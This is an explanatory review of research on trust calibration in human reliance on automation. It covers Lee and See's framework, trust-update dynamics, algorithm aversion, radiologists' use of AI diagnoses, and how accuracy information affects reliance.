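# Trust calibration in human reliance on automation: why trust based only on capability leads to over-reliance

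## What does it mean to trust a machine the right amount?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and what that system can do. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have pursued the idea since the 1980s to help operators perform better alongside autonomous technology, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026). Much of the older work concerns autopilots, ship navigation and process plants, while newer work covers medical classifiers, language models and AI agents.

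Suppose a programmer asks a language model for some code and gets back a suggestion that looks right. She can accept it, check it line by line, or write her own. Trust is what she expects of the tool in general, and reliance is accepting this particular suggestion. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe a case where the code has a security hole and the programmer accepts it, although she may have the expertise to do otherwise. She may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have been in a hurry and accepted the code even though she did not think much of the tool.

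Many programmers seem to use, or plan to use, AI tools they distrust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 49,000 developers, in which use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, 46 percent distrusted the tools' accuracy, and 33 percent trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 percent must both distrust the tools and use them or plan to, because 84 and 46 add up to 130. Using a tool doesn't necessarily mean accepting its output, though, because a wary developer can check every line.

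Students in the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) showed a similar split. They credited instructors and teaching assistants with more authority than AI systems but turned to the AI systems more, because asking a person had social drawbacks. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) cite research showing the opposite mismatch, in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk too high.

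### From belief to behaviour

Most of this literature uses the definition of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004): "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to harm. The agent can be a machine or another person. Someone who does not depend on a machine does not need to trust it, and a programmer who could verify a machine's whole suggestion at a glance would hardly need to. Trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely.

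Other researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Some authors equate trust with the act of relying. Lee and See organise these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour. The programmer believes that her colleagues like the assistant and that its recent suggestions worked. From these beliefs she forms an attitude, a general expectation that it will help her. She then intends to let it write the routine parts of the program, and finally she accepts or rejects this suggestion.

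Researchers need to distinguish trust from the behaviour it influences, because if they infer trust directly from behaviour, they will mistake other influences for trust. In Lee and See's model, workload, the effort of engaging the system, perceived risk and self-confidence all combine with trust to form the intention to rely on the system. People may also use a system experimentally, to find out how it behaves. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that someone who trusts a system highly may still do the task herself when the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

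People's reliance on automation depends partly on their confidence in themselves. Lee and Moray found in 1994 that operators who were confident in themselves and doubtful of the automatic controller tended to keep manual control, while those with little self-confidence tended to hand control over. In a study of a car navigation aid, which Lee and See also review, the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The errors alone cannot explain that difference; drivers in the familiar city also believed they could find their own way. Such self-confidence can be misplaced. In one experiment, people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid, even though the experimenters had modelled the aid's performance on the participants' own to make the two exactly equal.

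Time matters at a later step, between intention and action. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have the few seconds needed to switch it on. Time pressure can also make people rely on the machine, and Schlicker and colleagues warn that behaviour which looks like trust may only reflect a deadline. Similarly, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments on AI advice in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that people in some jobs have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

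The model is also a loop, because relying on a system lets a person see how it behaves, usually through a display, and what she sees changes her beliefs and so her trust. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing new about how the automatic controller would have run it. Reputation and gossip also affect people's beliefs, so they often trust or distrust a system somewhat before they have used it.

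### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating a task one should have kept. Under-reliance means rejecting correct output, or keeping a task the system would have done better. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in 1997.

Lee and See open their review with accidents caused by over-reliance. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its automated navigation had malfunctioned and nobody on the bridge stepped in. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a more recent example, a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Under-reliance is less dramatic. When some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers,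 the mills lost part of the controllers' benefit.

Overtrust, meaning trust that exceeds a machine's capability, is an attitude, while over-reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. A hurried programmer who accepts bad code from a tool she distrusts has over-relied on it without overtrusting it, and a lecture on the tool's limits would not have helped her much. Anyone who claims that a certain kind of trust causes over-reliance therefore has to show that the trust caused it, rather than something else such as a deadline.

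Judging reliance one output at a time also means that a user can follow her best policy and still be counted as over-relying. Suppose an aid is right nine times in ten, its user would be right seven times in ten on her own, and nothing indicates which of the aid's answers are wrong. Her best policy is to accept them all, but by the definition above she then over-relies one time in ten. Lee and See allow for this when they say that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. A single accepted error is poor evidence of bad judgement, unless the person had some way of telling that this answer was worse than the others.

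### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use a graph to show when trust is appropriate, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust. If a coding assistant gets seven out of ten routine functions right, a programmer who expects seven is calibrated, one who expects nine overtrusts it, and one who expects four distrusts it.

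Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If three assistants are right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, and a programmer expects 68, 70 and 72 percent from them, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, since both sets of numbers average 70. But her trust varies by only 4 points while their accuracy varies by 40, so she will rely far too much on the worst assistant and too little on the best.

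Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function, situation or moment. With high functional specificity, the programmer trusts the assistant to write tests but not to handle time zones, because it is good at the first and bad at the second. With low functional specificity, she has one level of trust for the whole tool. There is evidence that people can trust one part of a system less than another. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones. The controllers were separate pieces of equipment, though, and one had visibly failed.

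Temporal specificity is how closely a person's trust follows changes in a system's capability over time. It is high in a driver whose trust in a lane-keeping system drops when fog comes down and returns when it clears, and low in one who revises her opinion of the car once a year. A system's capability can change even when the system itself does not. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of software for detecting viruses, which becomes less accurate as the viruses mutate.

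The graph makes the match between trust and capability look more measurable than it is. Capability might be given as a percentage of correct answers, but trust is usually a questionnaire rating, and it is unclear what rating matches 83 percent. Schlicker and colleagues raise this objection and prefer to ask whether a person's assessment of the system is accurate, leaving open how much trust should follow. The objection is reasonable, and the examples above avoid it only by expressing trust as an expected success rate. Schlicker and colleagues also point out how much the right amount of trust depends on the user. A novice might reasonably be satisfied with a diagnostic system that is right 85 percent of the time, while an expert who does better than that unaided might want 95 percent. Both can be right about what the system can do, and it still makes sense for the novice to rely on it and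 the expert not to.

### What trust can rest on

Two people may trust a system equally but for different reasons. In a 1992 study of people operating a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee and Moray distinguished three grounds of trust, which they called performance, process and purpose. Lee and See adopted the scheme.

Performance is what the system does, including its record, reliability and predictability. A programmer who trusts her coding assistant because last month's suggestions passed their tests is relying on performance. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. If she knows that the model learned from code written before a certain date, she has reason to doubt its suggestions for a software library released later, even if it has never failed her there. Purpose is what the designers made the system to do and whether the present use falls within it. A tool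 built to complete routine code may be unsuited to judging an encryption scheme. Users often can't base their trust on purpose unless somebody has told them what the designers intended.

Participants in the pasteurisation study rated their trust on a separate scale for each ground. Changes in how well the plant ran explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the process or purpose ratings, while the presence of a fault showed up most strongly in the process ratings. So people seem to keep the grounds apart, at least when they rate each one separately on a questionnaire. They also reason from one ground to another, since a long run of good results suggests a sound mechanism, and knowing the mechanism lets them estimate results they have not seen.

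This scheme closely matches one from research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman concluded in 1995 that people judge one another on ability, integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable) and benevolence (meaning the truster well). Lee and See pair ability with performance, integrity with process, and benevolence with purpose. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, find that ability carries over to software reasonably well but integrity and benevolence do not, since a program is not an agent with principles or kind intentions. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers.

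Some philosophers argue that trust requires a party capable of goodwill or commitment, so people can rely on an AI system as they rely on a chair but cannot trust it. One of them calls the idea of trusting AI "conceptual nonsense". Everett and colleagues, who report this argument, reply that even if it is correct, people may still treat AI systems as things they can trust. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This reply is good enough for explaining over-reliance, because an attitude can affect behaviour even if philosophers would give it another name.

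Everett and colleagues divide trust differently, into performance trust and moral trust. They put both process and purpose under moral trust, which concerns whether the system is "good". This grouping captures why people object to a capable autonomous weapon. But it also combines moral judgements with knowledge of process that involves none, such as knowing that a model has seen no recent code. Lee and See's three grounds keep such knowledge separate, which matters for asking whether understanding a system helps anyone use it well.

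The number of grounds for trust may matter as well as their kind. Drawing on studies of trust between people, Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and fragile when it has only one. They also report that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust that includes an understanding of the other party's motives. If this holds for machines, trust based only on a good record could collapse after a failure and leave people using the machine too little rather than too much.

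### How trust in capability can go wrong

Performance-based trust rests only on what a person has seen a system do well or heard that it does well. Calibrated trust is defined as trust that matches capability, so someone who trusts a machine exactly as far as it has proved capable appears to meet the definition. Knowledge of the machine's process and purpose then seems optional.

A user never observes a system's capability directly. She sees only the outputs she happened to get on the tasks she happened to set, and hears what other people tell her about theirs. Schlicker and colleagues argue that nobody can directly observe how far a system deserves trust, so people infer it from cues, and the inference can be fully justified by the available cues and still be wrong. They imagine a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, that is right 95 percent of the time on light skin and 80 percent on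 dark skin. A doctor whose patients have nearly all had light skin will come to expect about 95 percent accuracy. Her trust fits everything she has seen, but it is too high for her next patient with dark skin.

Published test results give her a larger sample, but *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for trust calibration, notes that a benchmark score summarizes a system's general capability in a single number, while appropriate reliance depends on its capability at the specific task.

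## How do people come to trust a machine, and how do they lose that trust?

Each time people use a machine, they see more of what it can do, which gives them reason to revise their trust in it. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers tracked these changes in trust using a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk ran from a vat through a pump to a heater, and the operator tried to pasteurise as much as she could. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulated plant to repeat the experiments in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). In Lee's version, milk counted as pasteurised if it came out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius. Cooler milk returned to the vat, and hotter milk went to waste. The operator could enter the pump settings herself or leave them to an automatic controller, which matched the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk.

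Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, ran two experiments on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and asked operators to rate their trust in the automation. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Operators used automation they trusted and checked it less, but tended to switch to manual control when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even a pump fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators may have taken such a fault as a sign of what the pump might do later, which is a sensible way to read it.

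In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, described in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. They controlled two pumps and a heater, each either by hand or automatically, for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

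### Trust lags behind performance

The effect of a fault did not all arrive at once. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that both passing and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series model, in which trust after a trial depended on trust after the previous trial, on the plant's output and on whether a fault had occurred. A simplified version, which keeps the lag but drops the separate term for faults, is:

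T(t) = T(t−1) + k[P(t) − T(t−1)]

Here T(t) is the person's trust after trial t, and P(t) is the machine's performance on that trial, measured on the same scale. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap between trust and performance that the person closes on each trial. If k were 1, her trust would always equal the machine's latest performance, and if k were 0, it would never change.

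Suppose k is 0.3 and trust and performance both stand at 80 out of 100. On trial 1, a fault lowers performance to 20. Trust falls by 0.3 × 60, or 18 points, to 62. Trust on later trials depends on whether the fault lasts.

| Trial | Trust if performance returns to 80 on trial 2 | Trust if performance stays at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 67.4 | 49.4 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 40.6 |
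| 4 | 73.8 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 75.7 | 30.1 |

Both operators revise their trust by the same rule, and their trust lags behind the pump's performance. The operator whose pump recovers trusts it too little for several trials, while the one whose pump stays broken trusts it too much, and on trial 3 her trust is still twice what the pump's performance warrants. A larger k would shorten the lag, but it would also make trust swing with every chance change in performance. With k at 0.9, a single bad trial would cut trust from 80 to 26.

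If the machine stays the same and the person keeps watching it, trust under this rule settles around the machine's average performance. Learning from performance can therefore produce well-calibrated trust, at least on the kind of task the person has been watching.

Lee and See report that trust fell during a lasting fault only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it, whereas in the equation trust falls until it matches performance. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large one that produced a constant error, and people would rely on automation they knew to be faulty if they had learned of the fault beforehand. If a pump always delivers ten percent too little, for example, an operator can compensate by setting it higher. Operators were evidently also learning something about how the machine worked, which the equation leaves out because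 its only input is how well the machine performed.

### The comparison with oneself

An operator deciding whether to use the automatic pump also has to consider how well she would run it herself. Lee's dissertation combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias for or against automation in a time-series model. The model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers, a range that Lee and See give as 60 to 86 percent. Few models of human behaviour account for so much, but trust was responsible for only part of the result. A further experiment found that the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, which they could have held before they saw the plant.

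The simplest rule for combining the two judgements is to use the automation when trust in it exceeds confidence in oneself. In the table, trust is at 62 after the one-trial fault. An operator who rates her own manual control at 60 leaves the automatic pump on, sees it work, and has nearly regained her old trust by trial 5. An operator who rates herself only five points higher, at 65, switches to manual. She no longer sees what the automatic controller would have done, so her trust stays at 62 and she avoids the automation indefinitely, although the pump has been back at 80 since trial 2.

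Lee and See describe this feedback loop and think it may explain why people differ so much in how far they trust the same automation. They also suggest it as one reason trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment after the automation improved. The loop is strongest for machines that carry out an action, such as a pump controller, because people can see what they do only by handing over control. When a system instead highlights possible targets on a screen, people can ignore its suggestions and still notice that they are good.

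Some people therefore need a reason to try a machine again before they can learn that it is trustworthy. An operator can escape the loop by occasionally running the automation just to see how it behaves, but not by always choosing what looks best at the moment.

Experience with automation also affects how willing people are to rely on it. In a study by Riley, which Lee and See review, students were more confident in themselves than pilots were, and less willing to hand tasks to automation. Riley attributed the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation.

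### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Yang and colleagues measured how an automated aid's individual successes and failures changed people's trust in it during a memory task. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, on each of 40 trials, tried to pick which of two pictures they had seen. They chose, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and marked their trust on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

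The simple equation predicts such a difference without any bias towards the negative, though psychologists often treat it as one. Count a correct recommendation as 100 and a wrong one as 0, and take a participant whose trust is 75 and whose k is 0.06. A success raises her trust by 1.5 points and a failure lowers it by 4.5, which is close to what Yang and colleagues observed. Someone who expects a machine to be right three times out of four learns more from an error than from a success, because the error is further from what she expected. The fit is only rough, and the equation also predicts somewhat different adjustments in groups with different levels of trust, whereas the experiment found no significant difference in adjustment between its three levels of reliability. Still, a steep fall in trust after a failure does not by itself show that someone has overreacted.

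Other results of the experiment are harder to justify. On some trials, a participant first chose the correct picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one. Trust fell by 5.0 points on average when participants followed the aid, and by 3.7 when they kept their own answer. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, so its error was equally strong evidence about its accuracy. The difference is an example of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out. This bias makes people lenient towards errors they catch, although they may miss similar errors when they are busier.

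The participants' own answers affected their trust too. A correct recommendation raised a participant's trust by 1.9 points when her own answer had been wrong, compared with 1.2 points when it had been right. The corresponding difference for wrong recommendations was only marginally significant. A skilled user is more often right before she sees the recommendation, so this suggests that her trust would grow less than a novice's after the same run of correct recommendations. Yang and colleagues reject the assumption that trust and self-confidence are independent for this reason.

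Despite these biases, trust ended up higher for the more reliable aids. After the last trial it averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70 percent of the time, 74 for the 80 percent aid and 82 for the 90 percent aid. That is good resolution, and participants achieved it in about ten minutes from results alone. However, they had feedback after every trial, which few users of real systems get. A longer questionnaire at the end of the experiment also showed less resolution, with average scores of 51, 54 and 65 that barely differed between the two less reliable aids.

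### Trust before there is a record

People often have some level of trust in a machine before they have seen it do anything. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with a high level of trust in its purpose. Faith, by which Muir meant an expectation that the machine would cope with situations it had not yet faced, was the best predictor of overall trust early on. The ratings suggested that dependability became important next, and predictability last. Muir had expected trust to develop in the opposite order, as it does between people.

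That order has not replicated well. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* reports two further experiments on a reprogrammed plant, one of them with engineering students like those in the original. Dependability was the best initial predictor in both. The samples were small (twelve men took part in the first replication in Jieun Lee's thesis), and the public has grown far more used to automation since the 1980s. Lee and See's explanation that trust develops from whatever information is available fits both sets of results better than any fixed sequence does. A newcomer to a machine may have a clear statement of its purpose but no record of its performance.

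Such information can be wrong. People respond more slowly to warnings that include many false alarms, but in an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. A stated purpose can also mislead, because it describes what the designers were trying to build, and they may not have succeeded.

Early experience also has a lasting effect. Lee and See report that when a system started out unreliable and later improved, people trusted and relied on it less than its improvement warranted, and that trust was more resilient when reliability started high and declined. The simple equation doesn't account for this, because with k at 0.3, the starting level of trust retains less than three percent of its influence after ten trials. Lee and See suggest that the feedback loop may be responsible, since a person who has a bad start with a system uses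 it less and so misses some of the later successes that would have changed her mind.

Lee and See also cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who expected automation to be perfect stopped using it when they found that it wasn't. A long run of successes can reduce the effect of the first failure on trust, but when people have only been told to expect perfection, the first failure shows them that what they were told was wrong.

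### Is trust based on performance fragile?

The evidence that trust in machines is fragile when it has only one basis is mixed, and little of it tests the claim directly. Studies reviewed by Lee and See found that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below some level, which looks like fragility. But the studies put that level at 90, 70 or 60 percent, so where the drop occurs must depend heavily on the system and the situation. The finding that people keep relying on automation with a known fault also fits the claim, because those people had more than the machine's record on which to base their trust.

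A single error usually does limited damage to trust. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one wrong recommendation lowered trust about as much as three correct ones raised it. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, studied drivers whose highly automated cars sometimes asked them to take back control. According to Jieun Lee's summary, such a request lowered trust only briefly, and trust kept rising as the drivers experienced error-free driving.

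Reliance may be more fragile than trust. The operator in the earlier example lost 18 points of trust, and whether she stopped using the automatic pump depended on her self-confidence being 60 or 65. When trust and self-confidence are close, a modest and reasonable loss of trust can completely change behaviour.

### Refusing a better machine

People often rely on themselves even when the machine is plainly better. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task and found a bias towards self-reliance. In questionnaires the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but Lee and See report that in practice they were more likely to reject an automated aid's help than a person's.

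The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done on their course. The experimenters told them that "thoughtful analysts" had built a statistical model for the same job. Participants then either saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, made 15 predictions of their own and got feedback, did both, or did neither. All of them then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

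The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they predicted students' results, and 90 to 97 percent larger when they ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83 percent saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even participants who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

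Their loss of confidence was partly justified, because the model was mediocre. In the first study, its predictions would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10, which means that fewer than two in ten came within five percentiles of the truth. Participants who had only the experimenters' praise to go on rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched it make predictions rated theirs at 2.49. Participants' own predictions would have earned only $1.38, but seeing these fail did not significantly reduce their confidence in them. After watching the model, people were about equally confident in the model and in the human, and most who were equally confident in both chose the human.

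Another of the studies separates self-confidence from trust in the model. When the experimenters paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the truth, and not only for close ones, participants became more confident in their own predictions and less inclined to use the model, although their confidence in the model hardly changed. Self-confidence doesn't fully explain the reluctance to use the model, however, because watching the model also made people less likely to choose it over a stranger's predictions.

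People do not always forgive a human partner more readily than a machine. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) ran a similar pasteurisation task in which some participants believed that another operator was running the pump, although it was the same automatic controller. Lee and See report that trust dropped quickly in both cases when performance declined. When participants believed their partner was human, however, their trust was less closely tied to their decisions about who should run the pump.

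The choice Dietvorst and colleagues offered was also unusually stark, since participants had to accept the model's predictions for every round or for none. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. People learn nothing new about an algorithm's accuracy from being allowed to make small changes. If being allowed to make them changes how many people use the algorithm, some of the aversion must come from reluctance to give up control.

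Experts with a lot at stake behave in much the same way. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight practising radiologists to look for prostate cancer in MRI scans from 75 patients. The radiologists made a diagnosis, saw the AI system's prediction and then gave a final answer. They were right 63.2 percent of the time alone and 66.2 percent with the system's help, while the system alone was right 69.3 percent of the time. It disagreed with each radiologist on about 23 of the 75 cases, and the radiologists changed their minds in only a fifth of these. When they overruled the system, they were right 44.4 percent of the time. Since the diagnosis was yes or no, the system must have been right in the other 55.6 percent of those cases.

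At least 30 days later, the same radiologists were shown how accurate they and the system had been, and had to answer a question about the figures to show they had read them. They then diagnosed 100 cases, half of them new, with the system's prediction on the screen from the start. They followed the prediction slightly more often, but their accuracy was still only 69.6 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for the system alone. On the 50 cases used in both rounds, their accuracy did not improve significantly. Because the second round changed both the feedback and when the prediction appeared, the effect of each can't be separated. Still, if a lack of performance information had been the main obstacle, providing it should have helped more.

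Chen and colleagues also took a majority vote among the eight assisted radiologists. In the first round, the vote was right 73.3 percent of the time, which beat the system. If all eight had copied the system, the vote would only have matched it, so their disagreements contained useful information that no single radiologist could exploit. This is a reason not to conclude that the radiologists should simply have deferred, although in the second round the vote did no better than the system alone.

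*Leaving money on the table* (2025) helps to explain the pattern. In this experiment, 127 people performed a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. They consistently got less out of the aid than an optimal strategy would have, and they fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. They did not rely on the aid more as it got better, which is a failure of resolution. Someone who relies moderately on every aid will under-use the best ones and presumably over-use the worst.

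### Which way trust goes wrong

Trust based on performance can therefore be too high or too low. One factor is change in the machine, since trust lags behind performance and so stays too high when a system is getting worse and too low when it is getting better. Another is whether people can see the machine's errors. Participants in the memory and forecasting experiments learned the true answer after each practice trial or round of advice, so they could see every mistake, and many of the forecasters then preferred an inferior alternative. The crew on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* had no such feedback and could mistake each hour without an obvious problem for another hour of successful navigation. In terms of the equation, they were recording high values of P while the true values were low, so they had no reason to trust the system less.

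The radiologists are a harder case, because they under-relied on the system although no step in the first round told them who had been right. They had, however, made their own diagnosis before they saw the system's. Without the true answer, a disagreement with the system shows only that one or both are wrong, and a radiologist who is sure of her reading will usually conclude that it's the machine. She then records an error that the machine may not have made. Someone with no opinion of her own has no reason to record the errors the machine did make. If this is right, an experienced specialist may under-use a system that a novice over-uses, even when both have seen the same outputs.

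## Why is it not enough to know how often a system is right?

Someone who knows exactly how accurate a system is can still rely on it badly. Suppose a system handles 900 routine cases and 100 unusual ones. It gets 98 percent of the routine cases right but only 40 percent of the unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 92.2 percent. Its user, working alone, would get 85 percent of the routine cases right and 80 percent of the unusual ones.

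| What the user does | Routine cases right (of 900) | Unusual cases right (of 100) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 765 | 80 | 845 |
| Accepts every answer | 882 | 40 | 922 |
| Accepts routine answers, does unusual cases herself | 882 | 80 | 962 |

If the user expects the system to be right 92.2 percent of the time and herself 84.5 percent, both expectations are perfectly calibrated, and they give her reason to accept every answer. She then accepts 78 wrong answers, 60 of them in unusual cases, where she would have made only 20 mistakes herself. Better calibration can't help, because her trust already matches the system's average accuracy. Knowing that average isn't enough to reach 962 correct answers. She also needs resolution, which means expecting much more of the system in some cases than in others, and functional specificity, which means tying those expectations to the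 right kinds of case.

She also has to recognise unusual cases, though she doesn't have to be very good at it. Each unusual case she keeps for herself adds 0.40 correct answers on average, while each routine case she keeps by mistake subtracts 0.13. Keeping a doubtful case therefore raises the expected number of correct answers whenever the chance that it is unusual is more than about one in four. In practice, the cases a machine gets wrong may not look unusual to a person.

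Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If a third of the user's cases were unusual instead of a tenth, the system would be right 78.7 percent of the time and she would be right 83.3 percent. She would then do better working alone than accepting every answer from the system, even though neither she nor the system had changed.

People can miss such a change even when it is obvious. In an experiment in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants looked for potholes with help from a drone's automatic inspection. When the weather turned bad, the inspection became less reliable than the participants. They could see and hear the bad weather, and an indicator showed that the inspection's reliability had dropped. Participants who received no other prompt still used the inspection about as much as before. Those who received an explicit cue to reconsider were better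 at telling potholes from other things in bad weather, though the groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

### Accuracy on similar cases

One remedy is to tell users how accurate the system has been on cases like the one in front of them. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends this for doctors who use AI systems. The recommendation draws on an experiment with 272 people, in which giving the system's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but giving its overall accuracy did not.

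For that experiment, reported in *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) recruited members of the public online and asked them to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, given details such as age, education and working hours. After 10 practice cases, participants each judged 40 cases for a bonus and learned after each one whether their answer was right. The AI system was right on 32 of the 40.

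One group worked without the system, and a second saw only its predictions. The other three groups also saw information about its accuracy: its overall success rate of 80 percent, its confidence in each prediction, or its success rate for similar individuals. To calculate the last of these, the researchers trained a second model on the first one's successes and mistakes. The second model sorted people into categories, and participants saw the first model's success rate for the relevant category next to the overall 80 percent.

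The researchers also chose the cases so that the figures would sometimes mislead. The confidence or similar-case figure was below 80 percent for four of the system's eight errors, which was a fair warning, and above 80 percent for the other four. The table gives each group's average score and its odds of accepting the system's advice, as a multiple of the odds in the group that saw only predictions.

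| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of accepting correct advice | Odds of accepting wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of accepting wrong advice with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
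| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Telling people the system's overall accuracy raised their odds of accepting its advice by about a third, whether the advice was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong advice was not statistically significant. They trusted the system more but got no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. If they had copied every answer, they would have scored 80 percent, slightly more than they did.

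By contrast, both case-by-case figures roughly doubled the odds of accepting correct advice and nearly halved the odds of accepting wrong advice that came with a low figure. But they also made people more likely to accept wrong advice that came with a high figure than people who saw no figure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that similar-case information was especially valuable when the system was "wrong but confident". In those cases, people who saw the similar-case figure accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

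The gains in accuracy were small. Compared with the group that had no AI system, the group shown the similar-case figure scored 3.5 points higher, or about one and a half more correct answers in 40, and the group shown the confidence score scored 4.5 points higher. The similar-case group scored only 1.9 points higher than the overall-accuracy group, which is about one standard error, so the scores alone do not establish that similar-case information works better than an overall accuracy figure. How people accepted and rejected advice is stronger evidence, because the effects there were much larger.

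A confidence figure for each case is useful only if it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice that was right on exactly half of them. The researchers scripted the advice and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. When they labelled correct advice high-confidence and wrong advice low-confidence, the advice raised accuracy by 20 points. When they reversed the labels, it raised accuracy by 2 points. People who had first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice labelled low-confidence were more likely to reject it than to accept it. The properly labelled and mislabelled advice came with different puzzles, which may explain some of the gap.

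More detailed information does not always help, either. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. They fell well short of the statistical ideal, and did about equally well whether the aid gave graded judgements or a plain answer.

Even people who understand a system's average accuracy may not rely on it appropriately. He and Buijsman used familiar analogies to explain a system's stated accuracy to people predicting the outcome of loans. The analogies made the figure easier to understand but did not produce appropriate reliance. The researchers suspect that participants overestimated their own ability, in which case they misjudged their own accuracy rather than the system's.

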